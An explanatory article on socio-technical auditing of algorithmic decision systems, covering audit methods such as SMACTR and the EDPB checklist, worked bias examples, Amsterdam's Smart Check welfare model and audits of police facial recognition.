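# Socio-technical audits of AI systems: what they cover, who should do them, and whether they change anything

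## What an algorithm audit is and what "socio-technical" adds

An algorithm audit is an independent check on whether an automated system behaves as it should. The system might rank job applicants, set prices, recommend videos or pick out benefit claims for investigation. The auditor might be an employee of the company that built the system, a hired firm, a journalist or an academic. A socio-technical audit examines the software and also the data, people, organisation and affected groups around it. Specialists disagree about how wide an audit should be, who should do it, and whether it does any good.

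### From housing tests to platform audits

Algorithm auditing took its name and much of its method from the social sciences, where an "audit study" is a field experiment on discrimination. Researchers prepare two or more applicants who match in everything except one trait, such as race, send them to the same landlord or employer, and compare the responses. They do this because few people will admit to an interviewer that they discriminate, and because statistics on who gets hired cannot rule out that some other difference between the groups explains the result.

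Gaddis (2018), in *Audit Studies*, traces the earliest tests to activists in the 1940s and 1950s, and the first large published study to England in the late 1960s. W. W. Daniel's team sent trios of applicants, usually a white English person, a white immigrant and a black person, to look for housing, jobs and other services. The team consistently found discrimination, and the results helped bring about the Race Relations Act of 1968, which outlawed it in employment and housing. A year later, two other British researchers used the post instead, sending 256 written applications for 128 advertised jobs. The US housing department ran 3,264 tests in 40 metropolitan areas in 1977.

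Early testers wanted reform as well as measurement. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes American civic groups that ran such studies jointly with researchers and sometimes met the landlords or employers afterwards to discuss the results. Later researchers preferred fictitious letters and CVs. These gave them tighter control and larger samples but weakened the link with the affected communities.

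*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) extended this kind of audit to software by proposing audits of internet platforms. It opened with the case of SABRE, a booking system that American Airlines owned and travel agents used. The airline's staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so they arranged the ranking to favour American's own flights. The company's president told Congress that this advantage was the reason for building the system. In 1984 the US aviation regulator required booking systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

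Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern platforms. How a program treats people depends on its data as well as its code, so even an expert who reads the code may be unable to predict the outcome. They favoured supplying inputs and observing outputs, as the housing testers had done. But the housing studies estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, none of whom mattered much individually, whereas an audit of a search engine concerns one named company with lawyers and a reputation to protect. They wrote that algorithm audits would therefore have "an inherently oppositional character".

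### What counts as an audit

The word "audit" has since spread to almost any empirical study of an algorithm, as Vecchione and colleagues complain. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines it more strictly, as an "independent assessment of an identified audit target" against "articulated expectations", with accountability as its stated or implied aim.

In that definition, "independent" means separate from the team that engineered the system, so a different team in the same company can qualify. The target must be a specific, existing thing, preferably in real use, although auditors who cannot access a commercial product sometimes examine an open-source component as a stand-in. The expectations can be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as exact as a numerical threshold in employment law. Accountability means that the result should inform a consequential judgement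 about the system, such as whether to redesign or withdraw it.

A benchmark test runs a model over a fixed set of examples and produces a score, which developers use to compare models. This alone is not an audit, because a benchmark can be run without anyone deciding what score a particular deployment should reach or acting on a poor one. For this reason, Birhane and colleagues excluded from their survey the many academic papers that study fairness or performance in the abstract. Auditors may still use benchmarks as one of their tools.

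Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, describe an impact assessment as a more open-ended inquiry than an audit into what a deployment might do to people, which the organisation responsible for the system generally conducts itself. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, add that an impact assessment ends in a list of risks, while an audit should end in a determination, such as pass or fail. Socio-technical auditors deliberately blur this distinction because they want audits to cover social impact.

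### Three positions for the auditor

The operator is the company or public body that runs a system; the developer may be someone else. In an internal audit, the operator's or developer's own staff do the work. In a commissioned audit, the audited party hires an outside firm and gives it access. In an adversarial audit, outsiders work without the operator's cooperation and rely on what they can observe or lawfully obtain. Government inspectors with legal powers do not fit neatly into these categories because they are outsiders who can compel access.

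Specialists use the terms "internal" and "external" audit differently. The *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) from Eticas, an auditing firm that does both commissioned and adversarial work, calls a commissioned audit "internal", while other specialists would call it "external".

| | The operator's or developer's own staff | An outside firm that the audited party hires | Outsiders without cooperation |
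|---|---|---|---|
| Eticas | Outside its two types | Internal, or second-party | Adversarial, or third-party |
| Raji and colleagues | First-party | Third-party, if engaged specifically to audit | External oversight, but not conventionally an audit |
| Lam and colleagues | Internal | External, given strong safeguards against conflicts of interest; otherwise internal | Critical third-party audit, but not conventionally an audit |
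| Birhane and colleagues | Internal | Internal | External |

These differences in terminology can make policy proposals ambiguous. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo audits by "independent auditors", whom Birhane and colleagues class as internal because they have a contract with the platform. A recommendation for "more external audits" could therefore mean more work for hired firms or more freedom for journalists, depending on who wrote it.

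### What "socio-technical" adds

The older audit studies often covered only part of a process, a weakness that Vecchione and colleagues call the "thin slice" problem. They cite a review of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. The rest generally stopped at the invitation to interview, and the reviewers found substantial further discrimination after that point. An audit that examines only an algorithm is limited in a similar way. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 algorithm audits, defines an algorithmic system as a socio-technical one, human judgement included. Yet it excluded nine papers because they studied how people experienced a system and five because they studied how a system came to be built or introduced, although a socio-technical auditor would want to know both.

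Gemma Galdon Clavell, director of the firm Eticas, argued for the wider audit at the first International Algorithmic Auditing Conference, which Eticas hosted in Barcelona and then Brussels in November 2022 (Recker, 2023, *Algorithmic Auditing International Conference*). She described a socio-technical audit as "an end-to-end inquiry into how a ...", from the choice of training data to the point where a person handles the algorithm's decision or feels its effect. Auditors who look only at the technology are "not really auditing", she said, because they see neither the harms nor the context (*Scrutinising AI requires holistic, end-to-end system audits*, Computer Weekly).

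To illustrate the difference, suppose a city pays benefits to 10,000 households, half in the north and half in the south, and 4% of claims in each half contain an overpayment. In past years, inspectors checked half of the southern claims but only a quarter of the northern ones. They found 100 overpayments in the south and 50 in the north, and the city's records list every unchecked claim as correct. A developer trains a model on those records to rank new claims by risk of overpayment, and staff investigate the 500 ranked highest.

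An auditor who tests only the model can measure how well its scores predict the recorded overpayments. She can also change a claimant's nationality, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the score changes. These checks are useful and would catch a crude fault. If she compares the two districts, she finds that the tool flags about twice as many households in the south, which makes it accurate when judged against the records, since they show twice as many overpayments there. But the records reflect where inspectors went, and she would have to ask the inspectors to learn this, because neither the model nor test data drawn from the same files would reveal it.

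The model test also covers only the ranking. If staff suspend payments to listed households before checking their claims, an honest household can lose weeks of income. That household appears in the auditor's results only as one of several hundred false alarms. She could discover the suspensions only by following a claim through the office or talking to the people who had lost their money.

Galdon Clavell (2024) sets out this approach as a written method in *Checklist for AI Auditing*, prepared for the EU's data protection authorities. She distinguishes between the model (the trained algorithm), the system (the whole technology, including its data feeds and screens) and the process (everything that happens to a case from its arrival to the use of the decision). Most of the audit concerns what comes before and after the model, because even a highly accurate model can do harm as part of the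 wider system and process. To pass, an operator must also have addressed proportionality, user involvement in the design, and ways for affected people to seek redress.

The same phrase has a narrower academic meaning. Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023), a group led from Stanford University, use it in *Sociotechnical Audits* for an algorithm audit combined with an experiment on the algorithm's users. They recorded the online advertisements that 244 volunteers received for a week, then paired the volunteers at random and swapped their advertisements for another week. People responded better to the advertisements aimed at them, but they also began to like their partner's more during the week of the swap. A test of the targeting algorithm alone could not have shown this. This kind of audit is still much smaller than the one Galdon Clavell has in mind, which also covers the organisation and the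 origins of the data.

### The Barcelona argument

Speakers at the conference broadly agreed that organisations were failing to examine their systems properly and that auditors needed a common method. Shea Brown, chief executive of the auditing firm BABL AI, said that most of the risk his firm finds arises where people interact with an algorithm, so auditors have to ask those people how they interpret the output and what they do with it. But he warned that if audits became standardised, there was "a danger that interrogation stops" and that auditors would lose the ability to uncover harms. An operator could then present a completed audit as evidence of good conduct even though nobody had examined the system closely, a practice that critics call audit washing.

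Galdon Clavell argued that audits should be adversarial. Outsiders could reverse-engineer a system from its behaviour and so expose earlier audits that had been "a tick-box exercise". In her checklist, however, the adversarial audit is an optional final stage, though highly recommended for high-risk systems. One of its uses is to verify that the information auditors received was complete and accurate. Eticas also acknowledges that such audits are possible only once a system is in use, and that they do not aim at a conclusive assessment. An outsider may therefore be able to show that an earlier audit missed something, but will find it much harder to show that the audit was sound.

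Computer Weekly also reported different doubts from others at the conference. Michael Veale, an academic who works on digital rights, accepted standards for some procedural and technical matters but objected to letting standards bodies settle political questions about fundamental rights. Jennifer Cobbe of the University of Cambridge said that even the best-intentioned audit cannot repair an inherently harmful system. Galdon Clavell agrees, writing that an audit starts from an existing system and does not prompt anyone to ask whether it should exist. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society wanted assessments to give affected people a basis for demanding changes.

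Galdon Clavell and Brown both run firms that sell audits, so they know the work firsthand but also stand to gain if the law requires more of it. Brown's later writing shows that he did not object to standards as such. He co-wrote the framework of Lam and colleagues, who call for public criteria and accredited auditors. They concede that direct testing may prevent rubber-stamping better than reviewing evidence supplied by the client. Their own procedure still relies on such a review, partly for efficiency and partly because auditors may not be impartial enough to judge tests they ran themselves.

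The conference produced an argument that depends mostly on three factual claims. One is that a wider audit finds harms that a test of the model misses. The invented city shows how that could happen, but only real cases can show how often it does and whether the extra interviews and site visits are worth the cost.

Another claim is that outsiders find problems that commissioned auditors miss. The best evidence would be two audits of the same system, one by an outsider and one by a commissioned auditor. Counting the scandals that outsiders have uncovered would be misleading, because journalists and campaigners tend to choose systems that already look suspicious, while a hired firm examines whatever its client puts forward.

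The remaining claim is that audit findings lead to change. Testing it requires evidence of whether the operator changed the system after the audit, whether the change reduced the harm, and whether a lawsuit or a new law would have brought the same result without the audit. Ramak Molavi of the Mozilla Foundation told the conference that auditing requirements would need strong enforcement, and that in data protection "we have nearly nobody enforcing the law".

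## Following a system from the choice of data to the decision

If the operator cooperates, an auditor can read its files, examine its data and interview its staff. She can then trace a system from the decision to build it to its daily use, looking for faults introduced at each stage. Two published methods for doing this are SMACTR, an internal audit procedure from 2020, and the checklist Galdon Clavell wrote for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities.

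### SMACTR and the checklist

SMACTR is named for its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed it for staff who audit their own company's products before launch. They borrowed from aviation and medical devices, where manufacturers already kept detailed records of how they arrived at a design.

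In scoping, the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it might harm. In mapping, they list the people involved, interview the engineers and begin a table of foreseeable failures. In artifact collection, they gather the development team's documents, including a model card, which describes a model's purpose, construction and performance for different groups, and a datasheet, which records where a dataset came from. They test the model only after this, starting with the failures they consider most likely and most serious. In reflection, they compare the results with the company's declared principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. All the documents go into a history file, which someone could later use to reconstruct the key decisions.

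Raji and colleagues demonstrated their method, SMACTR, on invented products, which did not show that it worked in practice. Medical researchers then took it up. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) gave separate tasks to developers, who can change a model, and to hospital staff, who can change only how they use it. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a co-author of that paper, led an audit of software that detects hip fractures. *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2022) reported that the software's sensitivity (the share of fractures it catches) dropped at the threshold fixed in advance, and that it failed repeatedly under certain conditions. *The Medical Algorithmic Audit* (Kale, Liu and Denniston, 2022) planned a similar audit of a skin-cancer triage tool already in use in Birmingham's hospitals. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which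 examines the social network from outside using part of its code, still cites SMACTR as the model for internal audits, but notes that the method assumes access to engineers and design documents.

Galdon Clavell begins with a longer model card. It covers the suppliers, the data sources, the variables, the goal the model optimises, the role of staff, the results for protected groups and the means of appeal. The auditor then records whether eight kinds of document exist:

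- an assessment of the impact on data protection or human rights
- permissions to reuse data
- data-sharing agreements
- ethics approval
- approval from the data protection authority
- a transparency report
- academic papers
- public code repositories

The operator has to justify each gap. The auditor then maps the system, looks for the points where bias could enter, and runs statistical tests. Finally, the auditor writes an internal report on problems and repairs and a public report. Follow-up reports come out periodically.

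The methods differ most in the standard they apply. SMACTR's auditors measure a product against the company's own principles, so a company with undemanding principles could pass easily. Galdon Clavell ties most of her questions to articles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, although the Board states that the views in the checklist are hers. She also insists on a public report, whereas SMACTR's auditors report mainly to their own management. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult for such auditors to be objective because they share an interest with the people they audit.

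### Deciding whether to build it

Although an audit starts from an existing system, Galdon Clavell's checklist includes questions about whether the system is needed. The auditor asks for evidence that the operator compared the AI system with other options, including methods that use less sensitive data. If the system replaces an older procedure, the auditor also asks why the operator wanted the change. At this stage, the auditor can test little beyond whether the old procedure was as bad as the proposal implied. The typical failure is what Galdon Clavell calls techno-solutionist bias, the assumption that a social problem has a technical fix.

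An internal audit has an advantage here because it takes place before launch, when cancelling costs less. One of the hypothetical products in the SMACTR paper was a tool for predicting child abuse. A missed case could lead to a child's death and a false alarm could separate a family, so Raji and colleagues thought the company might reasonably stall or cancel the project.

### Choosing and labelling the data

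The auditor asks who collected the data and why, who is missing from it, and who assigned the labels that the model learns to predict. She compares the people in the dataset with the people the system will serve, and checks whether the labels measure what the operator cares about.

Historical bias enters when records carry past unequal treatment into the model, as the inspection records did in the invented city. In a real case, a commercial American model that selected patients for extra care used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need, which understates the need of people who have received less care than they should. Predicting need directly would have raised the percentage of Black patients selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%, according to *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*. The researchers who found the fault had worked with a hospital, and *Access Denied* (2025) says this cooperation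 let them correct the model as well as diagnose it.

Population bias, which Galdon Clavell lists as selection bias, occurs when the dataset leaves out or under-represents some of the people the system will serve. Raji and colleagues also imagined a photo booth that detects smiles, trained on a real collection of celebrity photographs. In that collection, 77.8% of the faces were aged 45 or under, so the booth might work less well for older customers.

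Some auditors would also examine the working conditions of the people who label data. In *Why we need to audit algorithms and AI from end to end*, Marsh, who leads technology research at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, describes workers in Kenya who labelled violent and sexual material for AI companies at $1.30 to $2 an hour. A model trained on their labels could pass every test of accuracy and bias, so those tests would not reveal the conditions they worked in.

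### Building and testing the model

At the building stage, the auditor asks why the developers chose each variable, which algorithms they tried and rejected, and what the model optimises. Omitted-variable bias arises when the records leave out something that influenced past decisions. *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand* (Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a recruiter who favours smartly dressed candidates but never writes this down. If smart dress helped women more than men, a model trained on the recruiter's decisions would have no data on clothing and may instead give higher scores for whatever else in the files distinguishes women from men.

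Removing sensitive variables does not rule out discrimination, because other variables can act as proxies for them. The Dutch student finance agency used three apparently neutral factors to select students for checks: type of education, age, and distance from their parents' home. Auditors working with the agency's data and documents found that the system indirectly discriminated against students with a non-European migration background (*Can AI be Auditable?*, 2025).

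For testing, Galdon Clavell asks the auditor to define the protected groups and compare their outcomes and error rates. Otherwise aggregation bias can go unnoticed, because a good average can hide poor results for a smaller group. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found, for example, that IBM's software for recognising gender from faces was wrong for about 35% of darker-skinned women but no more than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Some groups are too small to give a reliable result. *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* recommends that a hospital record this as a gap in the evidence instead of assuming the system is safe for those patients.

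A developer's own test may also overstate how well the model works. The medical software company Epic sold a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model's reported score was between 0.76 and 0.83. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Outside researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and got a score of 0.63.

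### Putting it into use and monitoring it

Once the system is running, the auditor asks for the threshold at which a score triggers action, the instructions to staff, the logs, the complaints and the record of past errors. She checks whether live cases resemble the training data and whether error rates have changed. She needs different methods to find out whether staff trust the output too much or ignore it.

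A model can deteriorate without any change to its code. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* cites a study of four clinical systems in use, which found that calibration worsened earlier and more consistently than the ranking of patients by risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients it gives a 20% risk will fall ill, for example. If only ten do, the model may still rank patients correctly, but far too many may be sent for treatment. An operator that monitors only the ranking would miss this. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) argues for continuous audits because developers often revise these systems.

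### Why equal error rates can mislead

Galdon Clavell and her co-authors argue that an auditor who checks only a model's outputs for fairness may approve an unfair system. The following invented example shows how.

Suppose a region has 1,000 men and 1,000 women in a certain trade, and 400 of each would suit a particular firm. The firm has a reputation for not hiring women, so 500 men apply but only 100 women. In both groups, 40% of the applicants are suitable. A model selects 80% of the suitable applicants and 10% of the unsuitable ones, regardless of sex. It selects 190 men (160 suitable and 30 unsuitable) and 38 women (32 suitable and 6 unsuitable).

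The model selected 40% of the region's suitable men but only 8% of its suitable women. A test on the applicants' data cannot detect this gap, because 360 of the 400 suitable women never applied. On that data, the model looks fair. Men and women have equal error rates and the same selection rate of 38%, so the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, is 1.

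Galdon Clavell and colleagues compare three datasets to find such gaps: the training data, the data from live use, and reference data on the wider population, such as a census. In the example, women make up half the trade but only a sixth of the applicants. The auditor can see from this comparison that something is wrong, but can't conclude that the model is at fault. This firm would have to change how it recruits, because a better model would not help. The result also depends on the choice of reference population, since the share of women in the trade may differ from the share in the region.

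Their own demonstration is less convincing than the argument. They trained a model on American census records from 1994 to predict who earned more than $50,000, and compared their method with two standard fairness toolkits and the test in New York's hiring law. All three also flagged bias against women, though the model passed some measures in both toolkits. The extra data used in their method helped locate the bias by showing that the training labels were even more unequal than the model's predictions and that other variables revealed a person's sex. They also found too many men and white people in the data, but partly by comparing the 1994 records with much more recent population figures, a mismatch they acknowledge.

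### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam carried out most of these checks on a real system. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would pick out welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people while finding a higher proportion of faulty applications. More than half of investigations found nothing wrong, and an investigation could involve a demand for bank statements or a home visit.

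The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm project in 2025. The Pulitzer Center carries their story as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and Lighthouse Reports published a technical account, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the reporters' tests themselves and returned the totals. The reporters saw no sign of manipulation but could not rule it out.

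The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, limited it to 15 variables, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights. Its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

City staff first presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. They dropped several variables, including age, in response to its comments. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, which it said affected citizens' fundamental rights. It considered the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The model was also meant to detect honest mistakes, so that figure somewhat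 understates what it could find. *Slimme Check* (Openresearch.amsterdam, 2024), a later account from the project's side, credits the council with "valuable input" on the design.

The city then tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Officials had decided that a fair model would wrongly flag the same share of every group, so that the burden of needless investigation fell evenly. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the original model:

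| | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to face a needless investigation, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western nationality. But flags on Dutch citizens were more often wrong, so someone who preferred that measure could have called the model biased against the Dutch. Lighthouse Reports explains that narrowing one of these gaps tends to widen another when the groups differ in how often their applications need investigation.

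The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few operators do. They were biased in the opposite direction and needlessly investigated women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to Western nationals' applications that had needed investigation and to non-Western nationals' applications that had not, and less weight to the rest. The gap by nationality almost disappeared. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model could still discriminate against narrower groups, such as women with a migration background. The reporters later found that parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that the correction widened this gap, which the city never examined.

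In the live pilot in 2023, the model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at choosing whom to flag. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than non-Dutch. The project manager wanted about another year to refine the model, but in late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte. It went back to using caseworkers and had not corrected the biases it had measured in their decisions.

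The early tests found a serious bias before it affected anyone, and the comparison with caseworkers kept the city from assuming that the old procedure was fair. Only the pilot showed that the correction would not hold. Lighthouse Reports gives no firm explanation for the reversal. Some of it may have been chance, because there were few applications in each group. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts, who studies algorithmic fairness, told Cursor that discrimination can only really be established once it has happened.

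It was easier to predict that the model would flag too many people. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it. Galdon Clavell's standard questions include whether the training data represent the people the system will serve, and an auditor who pursued that question could have spotted the problem before the pilot. The council mainly objected to building the model at all, and better test results would not have answered that objection.

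### When nobody wrote it down

An auditor can trace a fault to its source only if someone recorded the choices made along the way. Raji and colleagues found that development documents are often missing or scattered between teams. The auditors they describe may write missing documents afterwards or order the developers to do so, but an account written from memory may leave out options the team considered and rejected.

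Reconstructing a system's history also takes a lot of work. *The algorithm journey map* describes an attempt to trace how one hospital algorithm came into use. The attempt took many interviews and workshops, and the researchers advise against repeating it for every system. Some gaps are impossible to fill later. *Machine Learning for Health* gives the example that if nobody recorded which scanner produced each image, an auditor cannot test whether a model works equally well on images from every scanner.

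Even Amsterdam, which disclosed far more than most operators, had this problem. When officials reran their analysis for the reporters, they could not recreate the original split between training and test cases. An auditor needs that split to confirm that the developers tested the model on cases left out of its training. The new figures for the corrected model also differed from the published ones by more than rounding could explain, although the overall pattern was the same.

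The public record is also inconsistent. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check marks the system as out of use but still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally than the existing procedure. The pilot contradicted that claim. The entry dates the pilot to April to July 2023, whereas the reporters' technical account gives June to August. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the end of the project in autumn 2024, about a year after Groot Wassink's announcement.

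Galdon Clavell's remedy is for developers to keep records from the start. They should track every version of the data, code and software libraries, note the algorithms they rejected, and keep a sample of the training data for auditors. Operators may still withhold these records as trade secrets. If the records never existed, an auditor can report the gap but cannot tell whether the developers skipped a check or did it without recording it.

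## Auditing the people who use the output and the people it affects

Even complete development records would not show what staff do with a score once they see it. Shea Brown told the Barcelona conference that his firm finds most of the risk at this step, though Computer Weekly reported no figures from him. Testing the model does not cover the staff member's decision, which is the one that takes effect, so audits need to measure it separately.

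An auditor can begin with the operator's log of recommendations and final decisions. She counts the overrides, or cases in which staff decided against the recommendation, and sorts them by direction and by group. A low count is hard to interpret because staff may be agreeing with a tool that is usually right or deferring to one that is often wrong. She also re-examines a sample of cases to check whether the overrides improved the decisions.

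She then asks staff what they think the score means. If a tool gives a benefit claim 80 out of 100, one official may read this as an 80% chance of fraud, and another as meaning that the claim looks riskier than 80% of the others. If fraud is rare, a claim can look riskier than 80% of the others and still be almost certainly honest.

### How overrides can make a fair score unfair

Suppose a city offers emergency rent grants, and 1,000 long-term residents and 1,000 recent immigrants apply. In each group 500 people are eligible. A tool recommends grants for 500 people in each group, of whom 400 are eligible and 100 are not, so it also wrongly refuses 100 eligible people. The tool treats the two groups identically, with the same selection rate and the same error rates. Staff then make the final decisions, with these invented results:

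| | Long-term residents | Recent immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Grants the tool recommended | 500 | 500 |
| Refusals that staff changed to grants | 100 | 20 |
| Grants that staff changed to refusals | 20 | 100 |
| Final grants | 580 | 420 |
| Overrides that corrected a mistake | 75 | 45 |
| Overrides that introduced a mistake | 45 | 75 |

Staff overrode the tool in 12% of cases in both groups, but mostly in favour of residents and against immigrants. This lowered the impact ratio from 1 for the tool's recommendations to about 0.72 for the final decisions. An auditor who looked only at the override rate might conclude that staff had treated both groups alike.

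This gap would not prove that staff were wrong, because they might have seen documents that the tool lacked. The auditor therefore has to re-examine the cases. The tool made 200 mistakes in each group. After the overrides, there are 170 mistakes among residents and 230 among immigrants. The total is still 400, so an average over all applicants would show no change in accuracy, even though the overrides reduced mistakes for residents and increased them for immigrants.

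The auditor can do this because the application files show who was eligible. Often, though, the decision prevents anyone from finding out whether it was right, as when a police officer rejects a facial recognition match and lets the person walk on. An auditor can then have experts judge a sample of cases afterwards, as Amsterdam did with the applications its model flagged. Giving staff different scores at random would produce stronger evidence, but it is sometimes unethical. Lam and colleagues, in their 2023 study of online advertising, point out that nobody could ethically make judges rule on bail with a series of different algorithms.

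Logs also don't show why staff go along with a tool. Eticas investigated this through interviews in its audit of RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, reports that prison workers supplied information to the system but said they did not know how it worked and did not feel able to contradict its estimates. The interviews suggest that a low override rate in those prisons would be poor evidence that the estimates were right, although they don't show how many estimates the workers would have changed.

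### The audit of police facial recognition

In police facial recognition, software compares a face with a watchlist of images, and an officer reviews each match before anyone acts on it. *A Sociotechnical Audit*, written by Radiya-Dixit (2022) for the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at the University of Cambridge, examines this arrangement in England and Wales. Its 41 yes-or-no questions fall into four sections: legal standards, technical reliability, human decision-making, and expertise and oversight. The questions on human decision-making cover officers' training, the reliability of their reviews, the recording of harms, protection for whistleblowers, and redress.

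Each "yes" scores one point, with no partial credit. If the public cannot find out the answer, the force scores zero. Radiya-Dixit applied the questions to three sets of trials and concluded that all of them failed to meet minimum ethical and legal standards. Adding up her scores gives these totals:

| | Questions | South Wales Police, live cameras, 2017–19 | Metropolitan Police, live cameras, 2016–19 | South Wales Police, phone app, 2021–22 |
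|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standards | 19 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Technical reliability | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Human decision-making | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Expertise and oversight | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 41 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Police forces often quote the false positive rate, the share of people scanned whom the software wrongly matches. Radiya-Dixit shows how this can mislead. If the software scans 10,000 people and produces ten matches, seven of them wrong, the false positive rate is only 0.07%, but 30% of the matches are correct. She calls the share of correct matches precision and argues that forces should publish it.

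She also reports precision after officers had reviewed the matches, which indicates whether the human check worked. In the live trials in South Wales, 24% of the software's matches were correct. Of the matches that officers accepted and then confirmed or disproved by approaching the person, 69% were correct. The equivalent figures for the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, were 19% and 36%. Officers evidently rejected many bad matches, but in London nearly two-thirds of the matches in this second group were still wrong. The comparison is rough because officers did not approach everyone whose match they had accepted, and it does not show how many correct matches they rejected.

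The total scores are harder to interpret. A zero can mean that a force did not take a measure or that it published no evidence of having taken it. The Metropolitan Police tested its software for bias but got no credit because it did not publish the results. Radiya-Dixit chose this approach deliberately to measure openness, but a force that scored 1 out of 41 did not necessarily lack the other 40 safeguards. She also gives every question equal weight, whether it concerns a legal duty or the translation of leaflets, and acknowledges that a better scoring system would prioritize some questions over others.

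She consulted 35 people, including some in police organisations, while designing the questions, but she scored the forces on public information. Apart from the precision figures, the section on human decision-making therefore mostly records whether a force had published suitable rules and evaluations. An auditor would need to observe officers to learn whether they followed the rules.

The audit nevertheless covered matters that a software test would have missed. South Wales Police had used live cameras at a peaceful protest against the arms trade without assessing whether this might discourage people from protesting. Members of the force made up 63% of those attending meetings of the ethics committee that oversaw its trials. The Court of Appeal had already ruled those trials unlawful in 2020, partly because the force had no clear limits on where it could use the cameras or whom it could put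 on a watchlist. The force's later phone trial scored higher, partly because the force published more about it and tested the app for bias first.

Police use has grown since the audit. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025) ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Its foreword credited live facial recognition with 962 arrests by the Metropolitan Police between September 2024 and September 2025, but an arrest count doesn't measure how many people officers stopped by mistake.

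The legal gap that Radiya-Dixit had criticised was still open when the Home Office consultation closed. Big Brother Watch, in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), complained that facial recognition had spread through police forces without any specific legislation. William Webster (2026), the commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, wrote in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* that the new framework must include "a meaningful regulatory regime". The campaign group Statewatch, in its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, called for a halt to the rollout until police forces had undergone thorough data protection and privacy audits.

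### Experiments on users

Auditors can experiment with online advertising in ways they cannot with policing. Lam and colleagues randomly paired participants and had them swap advertisements to test the industry's premise that people respond better to personalised ones.

The researchers built a browser extension called Intervenr, which detected advertisements on any website participants visited. In a spot check, it caught about 80% of them. In the first week it only recorded the advertisements, and in the second it made the swaps as each page loaded. Of the 402 people who set up the tool, 244 completed the study, and the researchers collected 537,945 advertisements.

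On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their interest in their own advertisements at 3.89 on average, slightly below neutral. They rated their partner's advertisements, which they saw in the second week, at 2.74. Their average rating of how well the advertisements represented them fell from 4.10 to 2.77. The drops appeared larger among women and non-white participants, so abolishing personalisation might be worse for some users than for others.

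The researchers had also asked participants about some of their partner's advertisements before the swap. After a week of seeing such advertisements, participants' interest in them had risen by 16.9%, while interest in their own had fallen by 1.6%. Lam and colleagues suggest that familiarity may largely explain why targeting seems to work, which would weaken the case for collecting so much personal data.

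To learn how the same people's tastes shift when the algorithm treats them differently, auditors have to change what those people see. An input-output test could have shown which kinds of people receive which advertisements, and a survey could have shown how much those people liked the ads, but neither could have measured that shift.

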